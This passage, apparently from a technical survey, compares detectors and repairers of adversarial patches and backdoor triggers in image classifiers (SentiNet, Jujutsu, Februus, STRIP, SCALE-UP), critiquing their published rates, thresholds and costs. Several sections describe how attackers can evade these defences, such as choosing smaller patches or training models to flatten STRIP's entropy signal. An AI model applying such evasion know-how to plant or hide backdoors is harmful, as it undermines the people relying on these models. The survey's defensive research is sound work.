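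In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, pasting the region at random covered the main object in the held-out image, and the classifier returned "sloth bear", the label of the clean image the region had come from. With the region in the least salient place, the classifier did not return that label. Over a larger set of ImageNet images with patches covering 10% of the picture, using the least salient place lowered the false alarm rate from 2.9% to 1.55%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 99.07% to 98.35%.

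Using two held-out images also reduces false alarms. Suppose a natural region carries its label over to each image with probability q, independently of the other. Requiring the label to carry over to both cuts the false alarm rate from q to q². If q is 5%, the rate falls to 0.25%.

Using more held-out images reduced false alarms, but by less than simple multiplication predicts. The false alarm rate was 4.78% with one held-out image, 1.76% with two and 0.82% with three. Squaring 4.78% gives a predicted rate of 0.23% for two images, so the actual rate was more than seven times as high as predicted.

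A likely reason is that q varies between regions. Suppose that nine in ten clean images have a region that never carries over, and that the tenth has one, such as an entire small bird, that carries over half the time. Testing on one held-out image gives a false alarm rate of 5%. Testing on two gives 2.5%, because a region that carries over to the first image has a 50% chance of carrying over to the second. Adding images removes accidental matches but does little about objects that really dominate other pictures.

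These measurements seem to include a further check that cancels some alarms (described below), so 4.78% isn't a direct estimate of q. Even so, if every region had the same q, each added image would multiply the false alarm rate by the same factor. The factor rose from 0.37 for the second image to 0.47 for the third, which fits the idea that the remaining false alarms come from regions with a higher q.

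A stricter rule also misses more attacks, since a patch goes undetected if it fails on any one of the held-out images. The detection rate fell from 98.79% with one image to 97.58% with two and 96.40% with three. Chen and colleagues chose two images after comparing these results, and chose the size of the box the same way, so they used attacked images to set up Jujutsu, though not to train it. The way SentiNet sets its boundary is closer to what a defender could do before seeing any attack.

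Both tests count a match only when the pasted region produces the original label, so they are designed for attacks with a fixed target. They also assume that the trigger works on images of any class, as Guo and colleagues point out for SentiNet. SentiNet depends less on this assumption than Jujutsu, which requires a match on both of its test images. A trigger that worked on 40% of test images would produce matches on about 40 of SentiNet's 100, which might be enough for an alarm if the average confidence stayed high. It would produce matches on both of Jujutsu's images only about 16% of the time.

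### Cancelling false alarms by reconstructing the image

When both held-out images receive the original label, Jujutsu checks once more before accepting the alarm. It masks pixels inside the suspicious box and fills them in with PICnet, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that completes missing parts of pictures. A GAN trains a generator, which makes images, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones, and this makes the generator's images more realistic.

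The classifier then labels the reconstructed image. If the label has changed, Jujutsu keeps the alarm and returns the new label. If it hasn't, Jujutsu cancels the alarm, because the rest of the picture was enough to support the label. Removing a toaster patch from a photograph of a dog should change the label, since nothing else in the photograph looks like a toaster.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the check with a clean photograph of a Chihuahua. When they pasted the dog onto a picture of a wading bird, the classifier labelled the result "Chihuahua", which would have caused a false alarm. After Jujutsu masked and filled in 25% or 50% of the pixels in the box, the classifier still recognised the Chihuahua, so Jujutsu cancelled the alarm. At 75% or 100%, too little of the dog was left for the classifier to recognise, and the false alarm remained.

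The defender therefore has to choose what share of pixels to mask. The table gives results for ImageNet, averaged over patches covering 5%, 6% and 7% of the image. The last column is the share of attacked images that the classifier labelled correctly after the repair.

| Share of the box masked | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Attacked images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 96.9% | 4.0% | n/a |
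| 25% | 53.7% | 0.34% | 42.0% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 0.95% | 69.7% |
| 75% | 96.9% | 1.67% | 73.5% |
| 100% | 96.9% | 1.74% | 77.5% |

Masking the whole box removed more than half of the false alarms and hardly affected detection. Masking only a quarter of it removed most of the remaining false alarms, but also almost half of the correct alarms. This happened because enough of the patch survived to keep forcing its label, and the GAN fills gaps to match their surroundings, which were mostly patch. At this setting, leaving the masked pixels blank worked better than filling them with the GAN, with a detection rate of 81.6%.

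When the whole box was masked, leaving it blank and filling it with pixels reconstructed by the GAN gave nearly the same detection and false alarm rates. The GAN was more useful for recovering the correct label, especially on faces. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the classifier classified 64.6% of the attacked faces correctly after reconstruction, compared with 48.1% when the box was left blank.

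The reconstruction check is a poor detector without the pasting test. Chen and colleagues tested it alone against patches that cause any wrong label, where matching labels can't reveal the attack, and the false alarm rate was 44%. Clean images trigger false alarms because their labels often depend on the most salient fifth of the picture, which a GAN can't always restore.

### Februus repairs every input

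A self-driving car that discards a suspicious picture of a road sign still has to decide whether to stop. For this reason, *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) does not try to detect attacks. It assumes that every incoming image may contain a trigger, removes the image's most influential region, fills in the gap and passes the result to the classifier.

A grey box covers each part of the image where the Grad-CAM map exceeds a threshold. The defender sets the threshold once for each task, at the value that removes the largest region while lowering accuracy on clean held-out images by less than 2 percentage points. This limit on lost accuracy replaces SentiNet's test of how unusual a region is.

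A GAN then fills in the grey area. Doan and colleagues trained it on clean images with grey boxes of random sizes in random places, because a defender can't know the shape or position of the trigger. The generator has to keep two quantities low:

L = E‖M ⊙ (G(x, M) − x)‖ + γ(L_global + L_local)

M marks the missing area, G(x, M) is the repaired image, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term measures how far the repair is from the original pixels. The second term, weighted by γ, comes from two discriminators. One receives the whole picture and encourages a repair that fits the scene, while the other receives only the repaired area and encourages realistic detail.

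Februus trains its GAN on clean images, which are easy to collect because they need no labels. The defender also needs labelled clean images to set the threshold, so Guo and colleagues are overstating it when they list Februus as needing no clean data.

Doan and colleagues tested Februus on four backdoored networks, with triggers that included a flower, a Post-it note, a flag on a shirt and a facial tattoo. Each trigger worked on every image before Februus repaired the images.

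| Dataset | Attack success after repair | Accuracy on clean images before | Accuracy on clean images after | Accuracy on triggered images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (everyday objects) | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% | 90.08% |
| GTSRB (German road signs) | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% | 96.64% |
| BTSR (Belgian road signs) | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% | 96.98% |
| VGGFace2 (faces) | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.78% |

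On both sets of road signs, the repair harmed clean images more than triggered ones. This makes sense if Grad-CAM highlights the sticker when there is one and the sign itself when there isn't, because Februus would then paint over part of the sign in a clean image. Without the GAN, removing the region lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

The loss of 1.65 percentage points on the German signs is Februus's equivalent of a false alarm rate, and it means about 165 more wrong labels per 10,000 clean images. A person could review 165 false alarms, but wouldn't know which labels the repair had made wrong.

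The loss is still much smaller than the 44% of clean images whose labels changed when Chen and colleagues reconstructed them without a pasting test. Differences in the task probably explain much of the gap. Doan and colleagues used networks with 10 to 170 classes and tuned the size of the removed region to protect clean accuracy. Jujutsu always reconstructs a box covering about a fifth of the image, and Chen and colleagues did much of their work on ImageNet, where a network can easily mistake a damaged picture of one dog breed for another breed.

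Februus doesn't test the region on other images, so it doesn't need the trigger to work on every input. Doan and colleagues built a backdoor meant to work only on photographs of 50 of the 170 people in their face dataset. Februus lowered the backdoor's success rate on those people from 97.95% to 15.24%, and the network then named 83.61% of them correctly. These results are clearly worse than those for ordinary triggers, but a pasting test might have found little evidence of the backdoor if few of its test images showed those 50 people. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* argues that most defences still assume one trigger that works on any input, and proposes two other filters for incoming images, based on lossy compression and adversarial learning.

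Februus also handled a trigger made of separate pieces, lowering the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.32%. It could disable large triggers too, but had more difficulty restoring the image underneath. When a Post-it note covered 25% of a German road sign, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but accuracy fell to 80.61% because the GAN had to fill in too much of the sign. Accuracy began to fall once the note covered more than 14% of the image.

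All of these tests used backdoors. Chen and colleagues first confirmed that the Februus code reproduced the published results on backdoors, then ran it against adversarial patches on VGGFace2. The network identified only 0.2% of the attacked faces correctly. They found that the patch's influence could fall below Februus's fixed threshold, which left the patch in the image. Jujutsu's accuracy on the same task was also low, at 37.3%, which they attribute to a GAN they had trained for only a week on part of the dataset.

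## Measured detection rates and false alarms

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on a trojaned network, a poisoned network and a clean network, and published the results between 2018 and 2020. The traffic sign test used the object detector Faster R-CNN, and all the others used VGG16.

| Model | Attack | Attacked images | Detection rate | Clean images | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
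| Trojaned face network (VGG16) | Stamp in the corner | 368 | 99.2% | 400 | 0.25% |
| Poisoned sign detector (Faster R-CNN) | Flower on a stop sign | 134 | 85.1% | 145 | 13.1% |
| Untampered ImageNet network (VGG16) | Toaster patch covering about 25% of the image | 338 | 98.5% | 400 | 4.75% |
| Untampered ImageNet network (VGG16) | Two slightly smaller toaster patches | 369 | 99.2% | 400 | 4.75% |
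| Untampered ImageNet network (VGG16) | Printed patch beside a banana | 541 video frames | 93.7% | 610 video frames | 9.8% |

SentiNet flagged 365 of the 368 stamped faces, 114 of the 134 signs with a flower and 333 of the 338 photographs with a single patch. It wrongly flagged 1 of the 400 clean faces, 19 of the 145 clean signs and 19 of the 400 clean ImageNet photographs.

The result on traffic signs is clearly the worst. The coarse saliency map probably contributed, but Chou and colleagues also blame the images, because some cropped stop signs were only about 30 pixels wide. An earlier version of their paper lists 130 attacked signs, which is probably a mistake, since no whole number of detections out of 130 produces the published rate of 85.07%, while 114 out of 134 does.

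When the main tests were repeated without subtracting the masks for other labels, the detection rate on faces fell from 99.2% to 87.8%. The trojaned network seems to respond to the stamp and the face together, so the original mask often covers both. On traffic signs, detection hardly changed, but the false alarm rate rose from 13.1% to 23.4%. Results for the toaster patch barely changed, with one more false alarm. That patch fills a quarter of the picture, so it probably dominates the saliency map and leaves little else to subtract.

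### What the percentages count

The detection rates cover only attacks that fooled the model, so they leave out 62 of the 400 photographs with the toaster patch and 32 of the 400 stamped faces. This makes sense if the defender only wants to prevent wrong labels. The most useful figure is then the share of all attempts that fooled the model and escaped detection, which was 1.25% for the toaster patch (5 of 400), 0.75% for the stamp (3 of 400) and 13.8% for the flower (20 of 145). The tests don't measure how many failed attempts SentiNet would detect, which some defenders may also want to know.

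Each test of a poisoned or trojaned network used a single trigger, and the ImageNet tests all used the same toaster patch design. The results on the 338 photographs therefore show how well SentiNet detects one patch against many backgrounds, but they give little evidence of how much detection varies between patches.

The samples are also small. Treating the test images as a random sample gives 95% confidence intervals on traffic signs of 78% to 90% for detection and 9% to 20% for false alarms. For clean ImageNet photographs, the interval around the 4.75% false alarm rate is about 3% to 7%. For faces, with one false alarm in 400, the interval runs from below 0.1% to 1.4%.

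Chou and colleagues also appear to have fitted SentiNet's boundary to the same clean images they used to measure false alarms. A boundary usually fits those images better than new ones, so false alarm rates may be higher in practice than the reported rates.

In their shorter paper, published in 2020, Chou and colleagues report an average detection rate of 96.22%, with 95.36% of clean images passing. Averaging five results from the longer paper gives almost exactly the same figures. Two of the five are for the same trojaned network, one with random noise as the inert pattern and the other with a checkerboard. None is for the printed patch. Counting the trojaned network once and including the printed patch lowers the averages to about 95.1% for detection and 93.5% for clean images passing.

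The correction is small, and with or without it, the average is a poor guide to any particular use. SentiNet's false alarm rate was about 50 times as high on traffic signs as on faces, and a defender usually protects only one of these systems.

For the test with two patches, the text of the longer paper gives 368 detections out of 369, or 99.7%, but its table gives 99.2%, which corresponds to 366. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

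### A rival team's measurements

Chen and colleagues ran SentiNet on ImageNet with patches covering 5%, 6% and 7% of the image. On average across the three sizes, it detected 73.04% of attacks and flagged 7.66% of clean images. Their own detector, Jujutsu, detected 96.89% and flagged 1.74%.

Jujutsu's false alarm rate of 1.74% was measured with its reconstruction check. Without the check, the rate was about 4.0%. The pasting test therefore accounts for a little over half of the gap in false alarms between Jujutsu and SentiNet, and the reconstruction check accounts for the rest. A defender could add a similar check to SentiNet.

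SentiNet's detection rate of 73% is lower than the 98.5% that Chou and colleagues measured on ImageNet. The most obvious difference between the two tests is patch size. In a 224×224-pixel image, a square patch covering 25% of the area is 112 pixels wide, while one covering 5% is 50 pixels wide.

The networks also differ. Chen and colleagues used ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layer has a 7 × 7 grid of cells for an image of this size, compared with 14 × 14 for VGG16. If they took the Grad-CAM map from that layer, their smallest patch was less than two cells wide, while the patch that Chou and colleagues used was about seven cells wide. Subtracting the masks for other labels, which Chen and colleagues blame for many of the misses, is more likely to remove a patch that covers so few cells.

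Some of the gap may come from how Chen and colleagues set up the comparison. They used 100 test images, following the published description, and fitted the boundary to 400 clean ones. But SentiNet was a competitor to their own detector, Jujutsu, and they had chosen Jujutsu's settings after seeing how it performed on attacked ImageNet images. They attribute SentiNet's false alarms to its pasting regions at random places. The published pseudocode does not do this, so the two teams may have tested slightly different detectors.

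SentiNet probably detects small patches much less reliably than large ones. The difference is too big for sampling error to explain, and there is a plausible mechanism for it. The 73% figure is weaker evidence of what a defender could achieve after adapting SentiNet to ResNet-50.

### Jujutsu on four datasets

Chen and colleagues tested Jujutsu on many more images than Chou and colleagues used for SentiNet. They used 10,000 images from ImageNet and 10,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes such as patios and restaurants. They also used the full test sets of CelebA, from which they selected 307 people, and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The detection rates in the table are for the pasting test alone. The false alarm rates are averages over the three patch sizes, and the last column is for the version that reconstructs the whole suspicious box.

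| Dataset | Detection, 5% patch | Detection, 6% patch | Detection, 7% patch | False alarms, pasting test | False alarms, with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 93.4% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 4.0% | 1.74% |
| ImageNette | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 8.8% | 0.91% |
| CelebA | 69.1% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Places365 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 0.5% | 0.20% |

Eleven of the twelve detection rates are above 93%. The exception is 69.09%, for the smallest patch on CelebA. That patch fooled the classifier on only 83.2% of the faces, and Jujutsu raises an alarm only if the patch also works on both held-out images. If its success on each of them were independent, it would work on both

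0.832 × 0.832 = 69.2%

of the time, which is very close to the measured rate. The same calculation is less accurate for the 5% patch on ImageNet, which fooled the classifier 94.1% of the time. It predicts a detection rate of 88.5%, but the actual rate was 93.4%. The close match on CelebA may therefore be partly luck, although a patch that works less reliably should be harder for any pasting test to detect.

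An attacker could reasonably choose a smaller patch that fools the classifier less often but evades detection more often. On CelebA, the 5% patch fooled the classifier and escaped the pasting test in about a quarter of all attempts (83.2% × 30.9%). The 7% patch fooled the classifier almost every time, but did so undetected in less than 1% of attempts.

False alarm rates depend heavily on what the pictures show. Chen and colleagues explain that the suspicious box in an ImageNet photograph may contain a complete object, but in a face or a scene it usually contains only a fragment. This probably also helps explain SentiNet's low false alarm rate on faces.

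Chance label matches may also contribute to ImageNette's 8.8% false alarm rate before reconstruction. With ten equally common classes, a randomly chosen held-out image has the same label as the incoming image 10% of the time. Two held-out images both match it 1% of the time, and pasting almost anything onto them could then set off a false alarm. Unless Chen and colleagues excluded matching images, this accounts for about one of the 8.8 percentage points, and more if only one of the two images sometimes needs to change its label.

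Reconstruction removed most of these false alarms while reducing detection only slightly. Averaged over patch sizes, Jujutsu's final detection rate was 96.9% on ImageNet, 99.7% on ImageNette, 87.8% on CelebA and 99.1% on Places365.

Jujutsu also performed well when Chen and colleagues varied the network and the attack. On six other ImageNet networks, it detected between 97.8% and 99.9% of attacks, with false alarm rates between 0.67% and 3.47%. The rates were 99.1% and 1.9% on VGG16, the architecture Chou and colleagues had used. With five patches per dataset, each aimed at a different label, Jujutsu detected between 94.0% and 99.5% of attacks. It detected about 99% of attacks with patches covering 8% to 10% of the image. It also detected 97.3% of attacks with rectangular patches, after Chen and colleagues gave it a rectangular box.

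The Jujutsu tests provide stronger evidence than SentiNet's because they include many patches and networks. But all the patches came from similar optimisation procedures, and Chen and colleagues did not test Jujutsu on poisoned or trojaned networks. SentiNet's published results cover more kinds of attack, but with much less variety within each kind.

### Printed patches on video

Both teams also tested their detectors on printed toaster patches.

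Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on video they filmed of an adversarial patch beside a banana. SentiNet flagged 93.7% of the 541 frames in which the patch fooled the classifier. It also flagged 9.8% of the 610 clean frames, about twice its false alarm rate on ImageNet photographs.

These figures come from 541 frames of one scene, which would last only 18 seconds at 30 frames per second. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so if SentiNet makes a mistake on one, it will probably make the same mistake on the next. The frames therefore provide much less information than 541 separate photographs. The test shows that SentiNet can detect a printed patch, but not how often it would do so in other rooms, under different lighting or beside other objects.

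Chen and colleagues placed a printed patch at various positions beside an iPhone and recorded about 430 frames with the patch and a similar number without it. The patch fooled the classifier in 80% of the frames that contained it. When Jujutsu reconstructed the whole suspicious box, it detected 95.9% of the successful attacks and flagged 5.5% of the clean frames.

Reconstructing only half of the pixels in the box worked better. Detection stayed at 95.9%, the false alarm rate fell to 3.0%, and the classifier correctly labelled 95.3% of the attacked frames after the repair, compared with 81.9% when Jujutsu reconstructed the whole box. Chen and colleagues suggest that the camera had already weakened the patch's pattern, so removing half of it was enough. They had also enlarged the box for this test to about 40% of a standard 224-pixel image, which left the GAN with much more to fill in.

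For digital patches on ImageNet, by contrast, the repaired images were most accurate when Jujutsu reconstructed the whole box. A defender who chose the setting from digital tests would have chosen the wrong one for this video. The frames again come from a single scene, and the two teams filmed different objects, so comparing 95.9% with SentiNet's 93.7% means little.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

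A detection rate of 98.5% sounds high, but it doesn't tell an operator how likely an alarm is to be real. That also depends on how common attacks are. If π is the share of images that contain a successful attack, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

dπ / (dπ + a(1 − π))

If one image in 10,000 contained an attack, a detector that matched SentiNet's results for the toaster patch would have a 98.5% chance of flagging it, but would also flag about 475 of the 9,999 clean images. Only about 0.2% of its alarms would be real.

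The next table applies the same calculation to other results, again with one attack in 10,000 images.

| Detector and test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet, traffic signs | 85.1% | 13.1% | 1,540 |
| SentiNet, toaster patch on ImageNet | 98.5% | 4.75% | 480 |
| Jujutsu, ImageNet | 96.9% | 1.74% | 180 |
| SentiNet, faces | 99.2% | 0.25% | 25 |
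| Jujutsu, Places365 | 99.1% | 0.20% | 20 |

The false alarm rate matters far more here than small differences in the detection rate. Raising SentiNet's detection rate on ImageNet from 98.5% to 100% would reduce the number of false alarms per detected attack by only about seven, while halving its false alarm rate would reduce that number by about 240.

Guo and colleagues write in their survey that SentiNet can reveal a trigger "with high precision". Precision usually means the share of alarms that are real, which would be very low when attacks are rare. The survey's table lists rates of about 85% for traffic signs and 99% for faces, which are roughly right for the two backdoors. But these rates are calculated separately for attacked and clean images, so neither is SentiNet's precision in use.

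For half of the alarms to be real at this attack rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one in 10,000 clean images. A test on 400 images is too small to show that a detector meets this standard. A defender would need to run the detector on about 30,000 independent clean images with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%.

How much false alarms matter depends on the use. A door camera that checks 200 faces a day at a false alarm rate of 0.25% would average one false alarm every two days, which a guard could easily handle. At the rate measured on ImageNet photographs, a busy camera would probably need another automatic check before its alarms went to a person.

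### Running time

Chou and colleagues estimate that SentiNet needs 2.5 seconds per image, but Guo and colleagues put the total time at three times what the classifier takes alone. The figures come from different versions of the SentiNet paper, which assume very different classifier speeds.

In the earlier version, Chou and colleagues measured 2.5 seconds for one pass through VGG16 on a Tesla K80 graphics card, regardless of how many images they processed at once. Selective search took 2.25 seconds, labelling the segments took 2.5 seconds, and each Grad-CAM map took 0.35 seconds. Running everything in sequence took 23.3 seconds. With enough hardware to run independent steps at the same time, the total would be

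2.25 + 2.5 + 0.35 + 2.5 = 7.6 seconds

where the final 2.5 seconds are for classifying all the pasted images together. This is about three times as long as one pass through the classifier, which explains the survey's figure. Without the extra hardware, SentiNet took about nine times as long.

The later estimate of 2.5 seconds assumes that a pass through the classifier takes 0.1 seconds, which means SentiNet takes about 25 times as long as the classifier alone. Chen and colleagues measured 5.56 milliseconds for a pass through their undefended model on a newer RTX 3090 card. A faster classifier doesn't shorten the two seconds of selective search, so the ratio rises as classifiers get faster. At 5.56 milliseconds per pass, selective search alone takes as long as about 360 ordinary classifications.

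The survey's multiple is therefore a poor guide to the delay on current hardware. Chou and colleagues suggest that a delay of several seconds might be acceptable for face recognition but impractical for autonomous driving. A car at 50 km/h covers about 35 metres in 2.5 seconds.

SentiNet also needs a lot of computation. With three candidate regions, 100 test images and two versions of each pasted region, it classifies 600 altered images for every picture it checks. Chou and colleagues estimate that running the analysis in parallel would take 100 times as much memory as ordinary classification.

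Jujutsu is faster, mainly because it skips selective search and pastes the region onto only two images. Chen and colleagues measured a detection time of 345.7 milliseconds, of which computing the saliency map took 340. They used 15 noisy copies of the image instead of their usual 50. If the time rises in proportion to the number of copies, the usual setting would take a little over a second.

The Jujutsu paper estimates that a faster saliency method could reduce the extra time to 6.7% of an ordinary classification, but this seems too low. The estimate assumes that the network can classify the incoming image and the two pasted images at the same time. Jujutsu needs the incoming image's label to find the suspicious region, and it needs that region to create the pasted images, so it must run at least two passes in sequence. Even with an almost instant saliency map, detection would therefore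 probably double the classification time.

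## Detecting triggers by disturbing the whole input

SentiNet and Jujutsu both spend most of their running time finding a suspicious region, and they can miss an attack if they pick the wrong one. Other detectors instead alter the entire input, run the model again and raise an alarm if the prediction is suspiciously stable. A large enough disturbance should change the predicted label of an ordinary photograph of a dog, but a strong trigger may keep forcing the attacker's label.

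### Blending with clean images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) disturbs each incoming image by blending it with clean ones. This mixes every pixel, whereas SentiNet pastes a single region onto clean images.

1. STRIP draws N clean images t_1 to t_N at random from a held-out set and blends each with the incoming image x, giving x_n = a·x + b·t_n. The weights a and b are the same for every pixel.
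2. The classifier returns a probability p_i for each class, and STRIP calculates the entropy of these probabilities, H_n = −Σ p_i log2 p_i.
3. STRIP averages H_n over the N blended images and raises an alarm if the average, H, is at or below a threshold.

Entropy measures, in bits, how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. With four classes and probabilities of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits, the maximum. With (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), it is 0.043 + 3 × 0.066, or about 0.24 bits. A blend of two ordinary pictures should give an entropy closer to the first value. If one picture contains a trigger, the classifier should return the attacker's label with high confidence whatever the other picture shows, so the entropy should stay low.

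In one example, Gao and colleagues used 600 poisoned training images to plant a backdoor in a network, with a small square in the corner of the image as the trigger. When they blended a clean handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the network's predictions varied. After they added the square to the 8, the network labelled all four blends "7", the attacker's target.

Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula averages the classifier's uncertainty about each blended image and doesn't measure whether the labels agree. Suppose a four-class classifier gives four blended images four different labels, each with a probability of 0.97. Every H_n is 0.24, so the average is also 0.24, the same as if a trigger had forced one label on all four. Taking the entropy of the averaged probabilities would distinguish the two cases, because the averages are 0.25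 for each class when the labels differ, which gives 2 bits. STRIP's formula works to the extent that blending makes the classifier unsure. It could raise a false alarm on a faint photograph if the clean images dominate the blends and the classifier recognises them with confidence.

### Setting the threshold and measuring detection

The defender runs STRIP on clean images, fits a normal distribution to the resulting entropies and puts the threshold at the percentile that matches the chosen false alarm rate. On one CIFAR10 network, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The lowest 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which puts the threshold at

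0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27

and Gao and colleagues used 0.28. The method never needs a triggered image. It does need the entropies to be roughly normal, and this cannot be quite right because entropy is never negative. For one network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a target of 0.05% gave a negative threshold, which could never set off an alarm.

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger, with N = 100. The table gives results for a target false alarm rate of 1%.

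| Dataset | Trigger | Mean entropy of clean images | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 98.15% |
| MNIST | Heart the size of the image | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 100% |
| CIFAR10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.28 | 100% |
| CIFAR10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 100% |
| GTSRB (German road signs) | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0.081 | 100% |

According to the STRIP paper, a 1% false alarm rate always kept missed attacks below 1%, but the missed-attack rate for the square trigger is 1.85%. MNIST is the hardest case for STRIP because the network stays confident even about blended digits. Its mean entropy on clean images is lower than the 0.24 bits of the confident prediction in the example above, so clean and triggered images have similar entropies. A threshold set for one network would be useless on another.

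On CIFAR10, by contrast, the gap was very large. With the small pattern, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029, and the highest of any triggered image was below 0.00000001. A much lower threshold would have caught every triggered image with fewer false alarms, but a defender who has never seen a triggered image can't know how low the threshold can safely go.

Gao and colleagues found that most of the triggered images STRIP missed on a small two-layer network had failed to produce the attacker's label, so those misses were harmless.

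STRIP also detects triggers that are too large for SentiNet. A Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image at 70% transparency worked as a trigger on 99.98% of images, and STRIP separated triggered images from clean ones without error. The margin was thin, however, since the highest entropy for a triggered image was 0.0024 and the lowest for a clean image was 0.0035. With a small trigger at 90% transparency, STRIP missed 0.1% of attacks at a target false alarm rate of 0.5%.

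### What STRIP needs

STRIP needs the classifier's probabilities for every class, but no gradients or internal values. A customer who rents a classifier could therefore use STRIP if the service returned full probabilities. The held-out clean images don't need labels. Fewer blends may be enough, since N = 10 still separated every clean road-sign image from every triggered one. At that setting, checking an image added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 for ordinary classification. Gao and colleagues suggest increasing N until the spread of the clean entropies stops changing much, which a defender can check without an example of an attack.

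The method's main assumption is that the trigger works on any image and survives blending. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor meant to work on only seven of CIFAR10's ten classes. It succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending a triggered cat image with a truck image may therefore weaken the attack. The entropies of triggered images still looked different from those of clean ones, but Gao and colleagues conclude that a defender without triggered examples probably couldn't detect this attack. Triggers that change from image to image also cause problems. None of these tests used adversarial patches, which blending may weaken more because the model wasn't trained to respond to them.

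An attacker who trains the model can also target the entropy directly. Gao and colleagues blended each of 600 poisoned images with 10 clean ones, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training data. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and clean and triggered images had similar entropies. But the entropy of clean images had risen from a normal average of about 1.1 bits to more than 3, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. A defender who knew the normal values would notice this while setting the threshold, before any attack. An attacker who aimed for a more normal entropy might avoid this warning sign, but Gao and colleagues did not test that.

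### Multiplying the pixel values

SCALE-UP (2023) disturbs an image without using any other images. It multiplies every pixel value by each of several factors, classifies the resulting copies and calculates the share that get the same label as the original image. A high share suggests that the image contains a trigger.

Arithmetic partly explains why this can work. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and anything above 1 is cut back to 1. Multiplying by 5 turns the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in a dog's fur into 1, so the texture disappears. A black-and-white checkerboard doesn't change, because 0 stays 0 and 1 stays 1. A mid-grey trigger would lose its pattern as the fur does, though it might still work if the network had learned to respond to its outline. A harmless black silhouette on a white background would survive and could cause a false alarm.

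SCALE-UP needs only the classifier's predicted labels, which is less than STRIP needs. It can test an input without any clean images, but a defender needs some to measure its false alarm rate. SCALE-UP assumes that the trigger's effect survives when the image is brightened and that the evidence for an ordinary label doesn't.

With five copies, the score can take only six values, from none to all. If 3% of clean images keep their label in all five, no threshold gives a false alarm rate of 1%. The defender has to accept 3% or never raise an alarm. This happened when researchers adapted SCALE-UP to a screen-operating agent, as described below.

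Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested SCALE-UP on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and averaged the results over several attacks and four network designs. When the attacker had poisoned 0.5% of the training data, 48.6% of attacks still succeeded, and with 20% poisoned, 84.3% succeeded. Much of this rise probably comes from the backdoor getting stronger with more poisoned examples. BadExpert, another defence in the same tests, left success rates of 66.8% and 98.7%, so SCALE-UP seems to have stopped some attacks, but far from most of them.

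Abad and colleagues write that filters such as SCALE-UP often preserve accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100 without any attack, however, accuracy was 62.4% with SCALE-UP and 82.4% with BadExpert. SCALE-UP probably rejected many clean images at its default settings, and tuning it for this dataset might give better results.

### How far published scores can be compared

STRIP's near-perfect results and SCALE-UP's poor ones come from different datasets, networks and attacks, and they use different metrics. Gao and colleagues report the share of triggered images that STRIP missed, while Abad and colleagues report how often the attack succeeded with SCALE-UP in place.

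This problem is common across the field. Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. About 73% of the defences relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10 for their tests, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. About 58% considered an attacker who knew of the defence, and about 5% reported running time. Two of STRIP's three datasets were also MNIST and CIFAR-10. STRIP is the second most common baseline in later papers, so many of them claim to improve on a detector whose published tests used images no more than 32 pixels wide.

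The team then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences, five attacks, four networks and three datasets. Results on small images did not reliably predict results on large ones. NAD, a method for repairing backdoored models, was among the best on CIFAR-100 but severely damaged accuracy on ImageNet. Only Metasift kept accuracy high and attack success low on ImageNet, but it filters training data, so someone who receives a finished model cannot use it. When the team repeated an identical BadNets experiment ten times, the attack's success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

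Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they say probably made several perform worse than they could have. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that defences are fragile outside their original tests than evidence of which defence is best. The 15 defences they tested did not include STRIP.

Gao and colleagues report that STRIP misses 0.46% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of clean inputs, against 5.74% and 6.04% for SentiNet. The difference is weak evidence about either method because, as they acknowledge, the datasets differ. SentiNet's tests included adversarial patches on ImageNet photographs, and STRIP's did not. The same table wrongly lists SentiNet as needing no access to the inside of the network, when SentiNet relies on Grad-CAM, which uses feature maps and gradients. STRIP's real advantage is that it needs less access and less time.

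A difference between two detectors' results is informative when the same team ran both on the same images and model and tuned both with equal effort. A gap of a few percentage points between results from separate papers is not a good reason to choose one detector over the other.

### Repairing images after an alarm

Februus repairs every image, whereas FIRE, the method in *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026), repairs only those flagged by a separate detector, such as SCALE-UP. FIRE changes the network's internal values for a flagged image and leaves the pixels and weights unchanged.

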